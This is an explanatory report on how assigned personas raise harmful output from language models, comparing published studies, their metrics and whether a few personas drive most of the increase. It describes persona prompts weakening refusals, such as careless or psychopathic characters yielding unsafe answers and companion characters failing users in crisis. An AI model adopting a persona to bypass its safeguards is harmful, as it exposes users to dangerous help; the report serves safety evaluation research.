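# How unevenly personas raise harmful output from language models, and what an average over personas hides

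## Personas, harmful outputs and how the effect of a persona is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests, such as requests for malware or for abuse aimed at an ethnic group. What it writes depends on all the text that comes before, including any description of who is speaking. A model instructed to take on a persona, such as a dictator or a careless and impulsive person, writes differently than it does by default, and with some personas it also refuses less often. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, measured the effect of 90 personas, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, measured the effect of 25. Both found that the increase in harmful output varies widely between personas.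 The measured size of an increase depends on what the researchers count and what they compare it with, and published studies differ on both.

### System prompts and persona prompts

A chat model's input has labelled parts, including the user's messages and the system prompt. The system prompt holds instructions that come before the conversation and apply to every turn, and people who use a finished product usually don't see it. A persona prompt is an instruction, usually in the system prompt, that tells the model which character to speak as. It can be very short, as when Deshpande and colleagues told ChatGPT to speak exactly like a named person and copy that person's style and choice of words. Li and colleagues wrote about 50 words per persona, listing adjectives from personality psychology (careless, disorganised and impulsive for one; sympathetic, warm and cooperative for another) and asking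 the model to express the traits without mentioning them.

The people who write these prompts often did not train the model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model providers, who train and release models, from model integrators, who typically build a product on a model made by another company or team. An integrator with a companion app or a game writes a system prompt to give the product its character. Providers write system prompts for their own chat products, and anyone with access to a model's programming interface (API) can write one too.

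A persona can change what a model refuses because a refusal is text that the model generates. Training makes an apology the likely continuation after a harmful request, but a description of a reckless speaker makes a different continuation more likely. Li and colleagues give an example in which they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for ways to plagiarise without getting caught. With a persona prompt describing someone organised, thorough and kind, the model declined in one sentence. With a careless persona, it expressed hesitation and then offered tips. This single pair of answers was chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

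### Other things called a persona

In this report, a persona is the character a model speaks as, such as Muhammad Ali, one of the characters that Deshpande and colleagues had ChatGPT play. Other researchers use the word for the user. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions about quitting smoking under different user identities, including a 16-year-old student and a retired pharmacist, and compared the advice. They did not give the models a character to play. The personas in the MLCommons benchmark are also users (typical, malicious and vulnerable ones), so a safety result broken down "by persona" may come from tests that never changed the model's own character.

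In security testing, "persona" can mean a role for a simulated attacker. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, had a model talk to automated voice agents while playing roles such as a disgruntled employee, to test whether the agents would give in. Findings about user or attacker personas cannot be applied to personas assigned to the model being tested without further evidence, because a model could respond quite differently to a fact about the person asking than to an instruction about its own character.

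### What researchers count

The oldest common measure is the toxicity score, a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier gives to a text. For most of the past decade the classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Deshpande and colleagues took five responses for each pairing of a persona with a topic and kept only the highest score, so taking more responses would raise their figures.

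*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and argues that the service was never fit for the role it came to play. Its score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe or common harm is. Jigsaw normalised the score on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a split that real conversations do not have. The service reads only the first 501 characters of a text and ignores who is speaking to whom. It also flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too readily. This over-flagging seems especially awkward for work on personas, because persona prompts are meant to change dialect and vocabulary, and some of a character's measured toxicity may be its way of talking. A classifier for rudeness can also underrate harm, since it is unlikely to give a high score to a courteous guide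 to fraud.

Scores from different years are not comparable either. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of a standard set of prompts in which the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. As of October 2026 Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access after February and will keep it active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released stored scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, which preserve a record of how Perspective scored them, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output.

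A second measure records only whether the model answered. When Deshpande and colleagues directly asked ChatGPT for something toxic about a topic, it sometimes complied and sometimes refused the same request. They repeated each request and called the share of attempts that got an answer the probability of responding. This measure shows when a model refuses less often, which a toxicity score can miss, but it counts a mild answer the same as a vicious one. The two measures can move in opposite directions. With the persona "a good person", ChatGPT answered slightly more often than with no persona (17% against 13%), but its toxicity score was lower (0.06 against 0.11).

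Most recent work uses the harmful output rate, which some papers call the attack success rate. This is the share of responses that a judge, usually another language model trained for the purpose, labels unsafe. Li and colleagues sent about 380 harmful requests in eight subject areas, from medical advice to cybersecurity, and had the classifier Llama Guard 3 label every response safe or unsafe. A rate of 20% in such a test means that one in five harmful requests got an unsafe answer, so it can't be read as the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The rate also doesn't measure how severe the unsafe responses were or how often the model refused harmless requests.

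The rate also depends on how the judge defines harm. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, used a detector that flags a response only if it accepts the premise of the request, follows the instruction and supplies details that someone could act on. Other judges use different criteria. When Li and colleagues ran three automated judges over the same 1,500 responses, chance-corrected agreement between pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard matched the majority in 90.5% of cases, but this somewhat overstates its agreement with the other judges because it cast one of the three votes. On a separate 100 responses, agreement among three human annotators was 0.71. This shows that people can agree on what is unsafe, but not that Llama Guard agrees with them, although the paper cites it as support for the classifier. By the researchers'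 own sorting, 38% of the responses about violence labelled "unsafe" were refusals. Even so, this rate is a better measure of whether a model gave harmful help than the other two.

### Difference, rate ratio and odds ratio

The harmful output rate is p₀ by default and p₁ with a persona. Unless stated otherwise, the persona effect is the difference p₁ − p₀, in percentage points. The rate ratio is p₁ / p₀. The odds of a harmful output are the harmful share of outputs divided by the safe share, and the odds ratio is the odds with the persona divided by the odds without it: [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

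In an invented example, a persona raises one model's rate of harmful output from 1% to 5%, and a persona raises another model's rate from 20% to 40%.

| Scale | From 1% to 5% | From 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 4 points | 20 points |
| Rate ratio | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The second persona adds 200 unsafe answers per thousand harmful requests and the first adds 40, so the second has five times the effect when measured by the difference. The first has the stronger effect by either ratio. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how many unsafe answers a product will give needs the difference, but may prefer a ratio when asking how far a persona erodes a safeguard that nearly always works.

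The same reversal occurs in real data. Guo and colleagues studied personas in the sense of user identities, giving models a memory of past conversations with a particular user. With one memory system, the harmful output rate rose from 14.5% to 29.3% on GPT-4o and from 8.6% to 20.6% on the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o has the larger difference (14.8 points against 11.9), but Qwen3-8B has the larger rate ratio (2.4 against 2.0). The paper's summary gives percentage increases, which equal the rate ratio minus 1. The largest, 243.7%, is a rise from 9.0% to 30.9%, a ratio of about 3.4. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) calculates changes in accuracy the same way, dividing the change by the score without a persona.

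For one model with one default, the choice of scale doesn't change how personas rank, because p₀ is the same for all of them and every scale rises with p₁. Scales can rank personas differently when the defaults differ, as they do between models or between kinds of request. The scale also matters when measuring each persona's share of the total increase. Differences can be summed across personas, unlike ratios, so the difference is the natural scale for asking whether a few personas account for most of the increase. They might if the effects have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values thin out more slowly than in an exponential distribution.

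Ratios are also sensitive to small errors when the default rate is low, as it usually is in a model with good safety training. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe, the invented rise from 1% to 5% appears as a rise from about 2% to about 6%. The difference hardly changes, but the ratio falls from 5 to about 3. Sampling error can distort ratios in a similar way. Li and colleagues report a default rate of 3.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 12 or 13 unsafe answers to 380 requests. Four more unsafe answers without a persona would cut every rate ratio on that model by about a quarter.

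When the baseline rate is high, the rate ratio has a low ceiling, since a rate of 40% cannot triple. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, which is one reason statisticians like it. The two ratios are nearly equal when rates are small but can differ widely when rates are large. For example, a rise from 40% to 80% doubles the rate but multiplies the odds by six, so a reader who takes the odds ratio to mean "six times as often" will greatly overestimate the increase.

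### The choice of default

All three scales need a baseline rate, p₀, which a researcher can measure with no system prompt, a plain assistant description, or a persona meant to be unremarkable. Deshpande and colleagues used two of these baselines. When asked for something toxic, ChatGPT answered 13% of the time with no persona, 38% as "a normal person" and 96% as "a bad person". The rate for the bad person is 83 points above the rate with no persona (a ratio of 7.4) and 58 points above the rate for the normal person (a ratio of 2.5).

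ChatGPT answered only 17% of the time as "a good person", which was set up with the same template, so the instruction to speak as somebody cannot alone explain the gap between 13% and 38%. "Normal" is evidently a character too, one less guarded than ChatGPT's usual assistant.

Studies are not always clear about which default they used. The neutral baseline in Li and colleagues has a system prompt that describes a helpful AI assistant of moderate personality. Its rate on Llama-3.1-8B is 3.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives the same 3.3% for a condition with no persona, so it is hard to tell whether two conditions had the same rate or one run appears under two names. The paper also has a control condition that puts five neutral example exchanges before each request and, by its description, contains no persona. The average rate there is 2.8%, but the rates listed under each persona range from 0.6%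 for the kindest ones to 9.1% for the careless one. Identical inputs should not produce such a spread at the settings used, which remove nearly all randomness from the answers. Some persona text was probably still present, so 2.8% is a doubtful estimate of the model's rate without a persona.

Guo and colleagues used a cleaner baseline. It keeps the assistant prompt word for word and removes only the information about the user, so any difference in output is due to that information. The equivalent baseline for a character is a neutral description in the same template and of similar length. A company deciding whether to give its product a personality needs a different comparison, with the plain assistant prompt it would otherwise ship.

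Using a baseline with no system prompt is a problem when comparing several models. Yousefi and colleagues used such a baseline in their smoking study, then added a short system prompt listing the core facts that every user should get. Total coverage of those facts rose on some models and fell on others. The prompt gave specific instructions, so its effect can't be taken as that of a neutral prompt, but the results suggest that part of a measured difference between two models' persona effects could come from how each responds to having any system prompt.

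## How much harmful output rises under different personas

In March 2023, Deshpande and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, write more than half a million short texts, most of them in the voice of one of 90 personas. They published the paper that December at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and wrote in its abstract that a persona could raise ChatGPT's toxicity up to sixfold. The model and its scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the personas and quote the sixfold figure.

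### ChatGPT in March 2023

ChatGPT suggested most of the names on the panel, and the researchers checked them. Sixty-nine personas are public figures: 15 dictators, 30 politicians, 12 journalists, 6 business people and 6 athletes. Twelve are common names with a country attached, such as Kai from Japan. The researchers wrote the other nine themselves, without biographies. One is "a good person", one is "a normal person", and seven are unpleasant (bad, hateful, nasty and so on). The researchers missed a few errors. Genghis Khan, who lived around 1200, is listed among dictators from the years 0 to 1000, and John F. Kennedy appears twice, so the panel has only 89 distinct personas.

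ChatGPT did two tasks under each persona. In the main one, it had to say something about each of 123 topics, mostly countries, professions, religions and other groups of people. It answered five times per topic, and only the highest toxicity score counted. The published results come mostly from requests to say something negative about the topic. In the other task, ChatGPT continued 2,000 sentence openings, once each. The researchers sampled these from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, so that mild and abusive openings were equally common.

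| Persona | Toxicity score, topics | Requests answered | Toxicity score, continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| Business people | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% | 0.12 |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
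| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |

When ChatGPT talked about topics, the public figures' scores were spread between those of the normal person and the bad person. Individuals within a category differed a good deal. Among five male politicians, Nelson Mandela averaged 0.13, Jawaharlal Nehru 0.14, Pierre Trudeau 0.20, Winston Churchill 0.23 and Richard Nixon 0.35, a range almost as wide as the one from business people to dictators. Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Male personas averaged 0.26 and female personas 0.22, though the male average may include the dictators, who are all men. Republican politicians averaged 0.27 and Democrats 0.25.

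The persona affected scores more than the topic or the phrasing did. Averaged over personas, scores ranged from 0.22 for topics about race to 0.33 for sexual orientation, and from 0.13 when the request was to say something good to 0.32 when it was to say something toxic. Across personas, they ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. Part of that range exists because the researchers deliberately included seven unpleasant people among the personas, but the scores for dictators and business people alone differ by 0.25.

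The effect of a named character depends heavily on the task. In the continuation task, the public figures scored much closer together. Dictators scored 0.16 and business people 0.11, and Nixon was only 0.02 above Mandela. The bad, nasty and terrible persons still scored far above everyone else. A likely reason is that a half-finished sentence from the web gives a model little chance to express a politician's opinions, while an instruction to be nasty applies to whatever it writes.

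The tables give averages for only ten of the 90 personas, namely the five politicians and five of the hand-written descriptions. The appendix covers every persona, but with only one scored answer for each, picked as an example of toxic output. Mandela's example scores 0.38 and the normal person's 0.59, both far above their averages. The examples also include two politicians, Nancy Pelosi and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who aren't on the list of personas.

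A few of these examples still help show what the score picks up. The bad person's answer, which scored 0.94, insults whoever asked the question and has nothing to do with the topic. Steve Jobs's entry is a harmless motivational speech but has a score of 0.47, so either the table contains an error or the classifier badly misjudged the speech.

### The sixfold figure

The headline figure in the abstract is arithmetically correct. The "terrible person" persona scores 0.64, which is 5.8 times the score without a persona, and in the continuation task the "nasty person" persona scores 0.53, or 5.9 times the default. But both personas consist only of an instruction to be awful. The ratios are lower for the public figures: 3.6 for the average dictator, 3.2 for Nixon, about 3 for Muhammad Ali, 1.4 for business people and 1.2 for Mandela. A company that gives its chatbot a character will probably choose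 one closer to these. The "up to" in the abstract is therefore an important qualifier, and people who repeat the number tend to drop it.

The figure also compares average scores, and a sixfold rise in the average doesn't mean six times as many toxic texts. If a text counts as toxic above 0.5, a rise in the average from 0.11 to 0.64 could increase the toxic share from almost nothing to a large majority, far more than sixfold. Deshpande and colleagues write that they measured toxicity when ChatGPT did respond, so their averages may leave out refusals. If so, the bad person persona answered over seven times as often as the default and its answers were also more toxic on average, so toxic text per request rose by much more than either increase alone.

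Keeping only the highest of five scores also changes the ratio. Suppose a model gives a toxic answer 5% of the time by default and 50% of the time with a persona, independently on each try. If q is the chance on a single try, the chance of at least one toxic answer in five tries is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, which is 23% by default and 97% with the persona. The ratio falls from 10 to about 4, although the difference grows from 45 percentage points to 74. Real scores are continuous and may not follow this pattern, so we can't tell from the published averages whether one answer per topic would have given a ratio above or below six.

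The strongest objection is that nearly all the numbers above describe what ChatGPT did when asked for something negative, which most people don't ask for. With the neutral request, "say something about" the topic, the average over the panel fell from 0.28 to 0.17. Deshpande and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that more than 8% of responses to the neutral request still scored above 0.5, with a maximum of 0.90, so ChatGPT did produce toxic text that nobody had requested.

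It is less clear whether ChatGPT did so as an ordinary character. The seven unpleasant personas make up 7.8% of the panel. If they scored above 0.5 most of the time, they could account for most of that 8% without the journalists and politicians. The paper doesn't break the figure down by persona. It also gives no score for ChatGPT without a persona under the neutral request, so we can't calculate a ratio for that request to compare with the sixfold figure.

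### The same personas on Chinese models

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) supply some of what is missing there in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, which repeats the experiment in Chinese on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They translated the personas and the prompt, dropped personas that seemed out of place in China, and replaced the topics with 240 social groups. They collected over 1.4 million texts and kept the highest of three scores for each combination. For the hand-written personas, they divided each score by the score for the same request and social group without a persona, then took the median of these ratios.

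On Qwen, the hateful person's median ratio was about 9.4 when the request was to say something toxic. On DeepSeek, the nasty person's was above 10 even with milder requests. On Ernie, the dreadful person reached a ratio above 40 when the request was to say something good about the group. On DeepSeek and Ernie, at least, a persona can have a large effect even when the request isn't for abuse. Unpleasant personas had little effect on Hunyuan, with ratios of 1 to 1.3.

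The figure of 40 is somewhat inflated, as Liu and colleagues note, because Ernie's default score for such requests is close to zero. They also estimated the average increase in score over the default for whole categories of persona. DeepSeek has the largest increase by this measure, nearly 0.40 for ancient dictators. Ernie is in the middle, with its largest increases around 0.22. Qwen's largest is about 0.15, and Hunyuan's hand-written personas add about 0.08.

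Hunyuan, whose toxicity stayed steady across personas, also refused most often. It declined close to half of all requests on the first attempt, compared with about 30% for Qwen, 20% for Ernie and 7% for DeepSeek. When playing unpleasant people, Qwen and Ernie refused less often than by default, so they gave more answers, which were also more toxic. DeepSeek refused more often in these roles, so its toxicity scores, which leave out refusals, overstate how much more toxic text a user would have received.

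Liu and colleagues also sent some requests ten times. Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30% to below 20%, and Hunyuan's from about 50% to just above 30%. Each attempt was a fresh conversation, so earlier attempts can't have affected later ones. The rates probably fell because, in their main analysis, the researchers count a request as refused only if every attempt fails. Keeping the worst of five answers follows the same arithmetic, and the number of tries alone can change a measured safety level by this much.

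Two weaknesses limit the comparison between the four models. The refusal detector was trained only on Qwen's answers, so it may miss refusals that other models word differently. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, and the researchers doubt that it detects Chinese insults reliably.

### Twenty-five personalities on four open models

Li and colleagues avoid several of these problems by counting unsafe answers. In their April 2026 study, they publish a rate for every persona on every model. The 25 personas are based on the Big Five, the standard model in personality psychology, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas set a single trait high or low. Another ten combine traits, such as low conscientiousness and low agreeableness for a "reckless antagonist". Four represent the Dark Triad, a set of malevolent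 personality types. Three of these cover Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and the fourth mixes them. The last persona is the neutral assistant that serves as the default.

The models are Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-3-27B from Google, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B from Alibaba. All four have open weights, so anyone can download them. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models answered the same 380 or so harmful requests three times under each persona, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

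| Model | Default | Lowest persona | Median persona | Highest persona | Highest minus default | Highest ÷ default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 2.7% (agreeable) | 15.7% | 41.4% (careless) | 38 points | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 7.0% (agreeable) | 33.4% | 53.3% (psychopathic) | 43 points | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 5.0% (calm) | 31.3% | 41.7% (narcissistic) | 39 points | 14.9 |
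| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 6.0% (calm) | 35.6% | 48.3% (psychopathic) | 44 points | 11.2 |

The medians cover the 24 personas other than the default. On Qwen3.5-9B, the median persona gave about eleven times as many unsafe answers as the default, and even on Gemma it gave three times as many. In this panel, then, the increase was not confined to a few extreme personas, though the medians don't show how much of the total increase came from the top few.

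The two Qwen medians are sensitive to which personas the study included, because the personas on those models form two groups with a gap between them. On Qwen3.5-9B, thirteen personas lie between 31% and 42%, and the next highest is at 21%. Without four of the upper group, the median would have been 19% instead of 31%.

Personas almost never made a model safer. Of the 96 pairings of a persona with a model, only two had a lower rate of unsafe answers than the default assistant, both with the agreeable persona. The difference was about two answers in 380 on Llama, which is negligible, and about 14 on Gemma, which could be real. On both Qwen models, every persona gave more unsafe answers than the default assistant, even those that sound like improvements on it, such as one that is organised, thorough and kind.

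A selection of the individual rates gives a better feel for the spread:

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| Narcissism | 35.0% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% | 53.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |
| Machiavellianism | 23.5% | 51.3% | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| Anxious (high neuroticism) | 31.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
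| Unkind (low agreeableness) | 11.3% | 20.8% | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| Calm authority | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Open to experience | 10.5% | 32.8% | 13.0% | 10.8% |
| Organised and kind | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Agreeable | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |

The personas rank in a similar but not identical order on all four models. Surprisingly, carelessness alone raises harmful output about as much as a full description of a narcissist. The result for "calm authority" is stranger. Its specification adds low neuroticism to the organised and kind persona. On Gemma, low neuroticism alone gives 14.5% and organised and kind gives 12.3%, yet the combination gives 47.8%. Li and colleagues print the prompts of only five personas in the paper, and calm authority isn't one of them, so it's hard to know whether the traits interact or the prompt's wording contains something the specification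 doesn't.

The wording of a persona prompt affects the rate of harmful output. Machiavellianism and narcissism have the same trait profile in this study and differ only in how the prompt presents them, but their rates differ by 4 to 12 points depending on the model. Sampling error is smaller, since a rate near 40% over 380 requests has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The top three personas on Gemma (53.3%, 52.5% and 52.3%) are still too close to tell apart.

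Rates also depend on the mix of requests. The careless persona on Llama gave unsafe answers to 60% of cybersecurity requests and 26% of requests for biased content. Even the organised and kind persona, which gave no unsafe answers to financial requests, gave them to 14% of cybersecurity requests. Averaged over personas, Gemma's highest unsafe rate was on misinformation (58%) and Qwen3.5-9B's was on violence (46%). The violence figure is doubtful because the classifier labelled many refusals in that area as unsafe. The researchers report that refusals made up 38% of the violence answers labelled unsafe. If that share applied to Qwen3.5-9B, its violence rate would fall to about 29%, but its overall average would fall by only about two points.

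Li and colleagues set the personas' traits to their extremes to get a clear signal, and they tested single requests with no conversation around them. A shop assistant persona with a slightly scatterbrained manner would presumably have a smaller effect than the careless persona. But the researchers took their adjectives from a personality questionnaire and did not look for words that defeat safeguards, so 53% is not an upper limit.

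### Gemma's high rates and small ratio

Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers 53.3% of the time under its worst persona, the highest rate of any model. That was only about 5 times its default rate, the smallest increase of the four models, while the others rose to between 11 and 15 times theirs. Gemma's ratio is smaller because its plain assistant already gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time, about three times as often as Llama's. If Gemma's default rate had been 3.3%, like Llama's, its ratio would have been 16, the largest of the four.

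The largest increase in harmful output from any persona, measured as a difference from the default, is nearly equal across models. It ranges from 38 points on Llama to 44 on Qwen3.5-27B, with Gemma at 43. Gemma gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests than any other model, both by default and under its worst persona, though the ratios alone might suggest that it resists personas two or three times better than the others.

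In relative terms, the worst persona raised harmful output less for Gemma than for the other models, though Gemma also had weaker safeguards to begin with. The ceiling on rate ratios doesn't explain this difference, since the odds ratios also differ, at about 9.5 for Gemma and between 21 and 25 for the others.

The other three ratios are rough because those models gave few unsafe answers by default. Qwen3.5-9B's default rate of 2.8% is about 11 answers. If we treat the requests as a random sample, the 95% interval for that rate is about 1.6% to 5.0%, so the top ratio could be from 8 to 27. The same calculation gives roughly 3.8 to 6.7 for Gemma and values above 7 for Llama and Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma's ratio is therefore probably lower than the others, but the order of the other three is unclear.

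These figures are not directly comparable with the sixfold figure for ChatGPT, which is a ratio of toxicity scores. The closest measure in the older experiment is the share of toxic requests that ChatGPT answered, which was about seven times the default when it was given the persona of a bad person. That ratio is within the range for the 2026 models, but the older share includes mild replies, so the match may be a coincidence.

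### Other characters and companion apps

Other recent studies, using their own measures, also find that characters differ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers a far larger set, 275 roles, on models including Qwen 3 32B. The model first took on a role and answered an unrelated question, then got one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The rate of harmful output still depended on the role, and a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel. A persona can therefore still affect harmful output when the role and the harmful request come in separate turns, whereas in the work of Li and colleagues they came together.

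*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that, at the start of a conversation, models with a persona complied with harmful requests more often than models without one in every category except discrimination. They also refused harmless requests more often, which harmful output rates don't measure. A rise in unsafe answers therefore doesn't show that a model has become more willing to answer everything. The gap in unsafe answers narrowed as the conversations went on. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) reports that toxicity varies consistently with the assigned personality trait, in line with the older results on ChatGPT.

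Companion apps look at first like an exception, because friend and therapist characters were apparently little safer than a bully. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used simulated users in a crisis to test three Character.AI characters, named Bully, Friend and Therapist, and the companion app Replika. The researchers counted a conversation as a high-intensity failure if it contained at least five red flags. Depending on the user, the failure rate was 30% to 100% at the earlier stage of the crisis and 70% to 100% at the later one. For two of the users, a young man and an elderly widow, every later-stage conversation with all four companions was a high-intensity failure.

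This evenness is partly a result of the measure. The average number of red flags per conversation ranged from 6 to 33 across the combinations of user and companion, but a cut-off at five doesn't distinguish between these averages because all of them are above it. With only ten conversations for each combination, moderate differences in the rate would be hard to see anyway. The general-purpose chatbots in the same study varied more. Grok failed in every conversation at the later stage, while Gemini, GPT and Claude had lower rates, but these are different products built on different models. Without a test of Character.AI's own model with no character assigned, we can't tell how much the characters contribute to the failures and how much the underlying model does.

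## Whether a few personas account for most of the increase

Some personas raise harmful output much more than others, but a few personas did not account for most of the increase on the four open models that Li and colleagues tested. The fifth of personas that raised harmful output most accounted for between a third and a half of the increase. That share depends heavily on which personas the researchers chose to test.

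### Heterogeneity, concentration and heavy tails

There is solid evidence that the effect varies from one persona to another. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues report that the variance in harmful output rates between personas was about 80 times the variance between repeated runs of the same persona. The runs reused the same requests, so this comparison doesn't account for error from the choice of requests. But sampling error on a single rate is at most about 2.5 points, which is too small to explain the standard deviation of about 12 points across personas.

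Concentration means that a small part of the panel accounts for a large part of the total increase. The simplest measure is the top-k share, which is the sum of the k largest persona effects divided by the sum of all of them. If all n personas had the same effect, the top-k share would be k/n. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, summarises the whole panel in one number. It is the average absolute difference between all pairs of effects, divided by twice the mean effect:

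G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the effect of persona i and x̄ is the mean effect. G is 0 when all effects are equal and (n − 1)/n when one persona accounts for the whole increase. Both measures can give odd values if some personas lower the rate, because negative effects shrink the total. A top-k share can then exceed 100%.

A random variable X has a heavy right tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(λx)P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive λ.

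Suppose five of ten personas each add 10 percentage points to the harmful output rate and the other five each add 30. The effects differ, but the two largest account for only 60 of the 200 points added in total, or 30%, compared with 20% if all the effects were equal. If instead nine personas each add 1 point and the tenth adds 41, the tenth accounts for 82% of the increase. The increase in this second example is highly concentrated, but the underlying distribution of effects need not have a heavy tail, because it may contain no effect larger than 41 points.

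A distribution can also have a heavy tail with little concentration. The Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed example, has P(X > x) = (m/x)^a above some minimum m. With a = 10, the top fifth of values account for 23% of the total, barely more than the 20% they would if all values were equal. In an exponential distribution, which by definition lacks a heavy tail, the top fifth account for 52%. So a high top-k share is not evidence of a heavy tail.

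### Ceilings on rates and ratios

A harmful output rate cannot exceed 100%, so a distribution of these rates cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. A distribution of persona effects cannot have one either, because a persona effect cannot exceed 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the default rate.

Rate ratios can be much larger than 1, but they also have a ceiling of 1/p₀, where p₀ is the default rate. In the study by Li and colleagues, the ceiling is about 9 for Gemma-3-27B, 23 for Qwen3.5-27B, 30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for Qwen3.5-9B. A ratio above 100 is possible only if the default rate is below 1%.

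Switching from differences to ratios doesn't make a panel more concentrated either. For one model with one default, the rate ratio minus 1 is the persona effect divided by p₀. Dividing every effect by the same number leaves each persona's share of the total unchanged.

Odds grow without limit as a rate approaches 100%. A rate of 99% gives odds of 99, and a rate of 99.9% gives odds of 999. A population of personas could therefore have a heavy tail in odds if enough of them produced harmful answers almost every time. With a system prompt, none of the 24 personas in this panel comes close to doing so. The highest rate, 53.3% for the psychopathic persona on Gemma, gives odds of only 1.14. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero but cannot rise above zero, so log probabilities can show a long tail of unusually safe personas but not of dangerous ones.

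Because the rate of unsafe answers cannot exceed 100%, a large average effect also limits how much of the total increase can come from one persona. In a panel of n personas with baseline rate p₀ and mean increase x̄, one persona can account for at most (1 − p₀)/(n x̄) of the total. On Qwen3.5-27B the mean increase is 24.6 points, so no persona could account for more than 16% of the total, even if it produced an unsafe answer every time.

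Unsafe answers on commercial character platforms may be too common for a few characters to account for most of them. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions to 16 platforms and report an average unsafe response rate of 65.1%. If each platform counts equally, the worst four would account for only about 38% of the unsafe answers even if every answer they gave was unsafe. This average is over platforms, not characters, but the same limit would apply to the worst quarter of any set of characters with an average that high.

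### Shares on the four open models

Li and colleagues published a harmful output rate for every persona on every model, but not the share of the increase that comes from a few personas. The figures below come from subtracting each model's default rate from its other 24 system-prompt rates, sorting the differences, and adding them up. The last three rows show what the figures would be if the effects were all equal, spread evenly between zero and a maximum, or exponentially distributed.

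| Model or reference case | Top 5 of 24 | Top 10 of 24 | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 77% | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41% | 73% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36% | 69% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 65% | 0.32 |
| All effects equal | 21% | 42% | 0 |
| Effects spread evenly | 37% | 66% | 0.33 |
| Exponential distribution | 54% | 78% | 0.50 |

The increase is moderately concentrated. Concentration on the two Qwen models is close to what an even spread of effects would give, and on Llama it is closer to the exponential case but still below it. It takes six to eight personas to account for half of the increase. Accounting for 80% takes 11 personas on Llama, 12 on Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B, and 13 on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with about five under an 80/20 rule.

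The Qwen figures are low because many personas have nearly the same large effect. On Qwen3.5-9B, the top 13 personas, more than half of the panel, each add between 28 and 39 points and together account for 81% of the increase. On Llama the effects decline more steadily, from 38 points for the careless persona to 15 for the eleventh-largest and less than 1 for the organised and kind persona.

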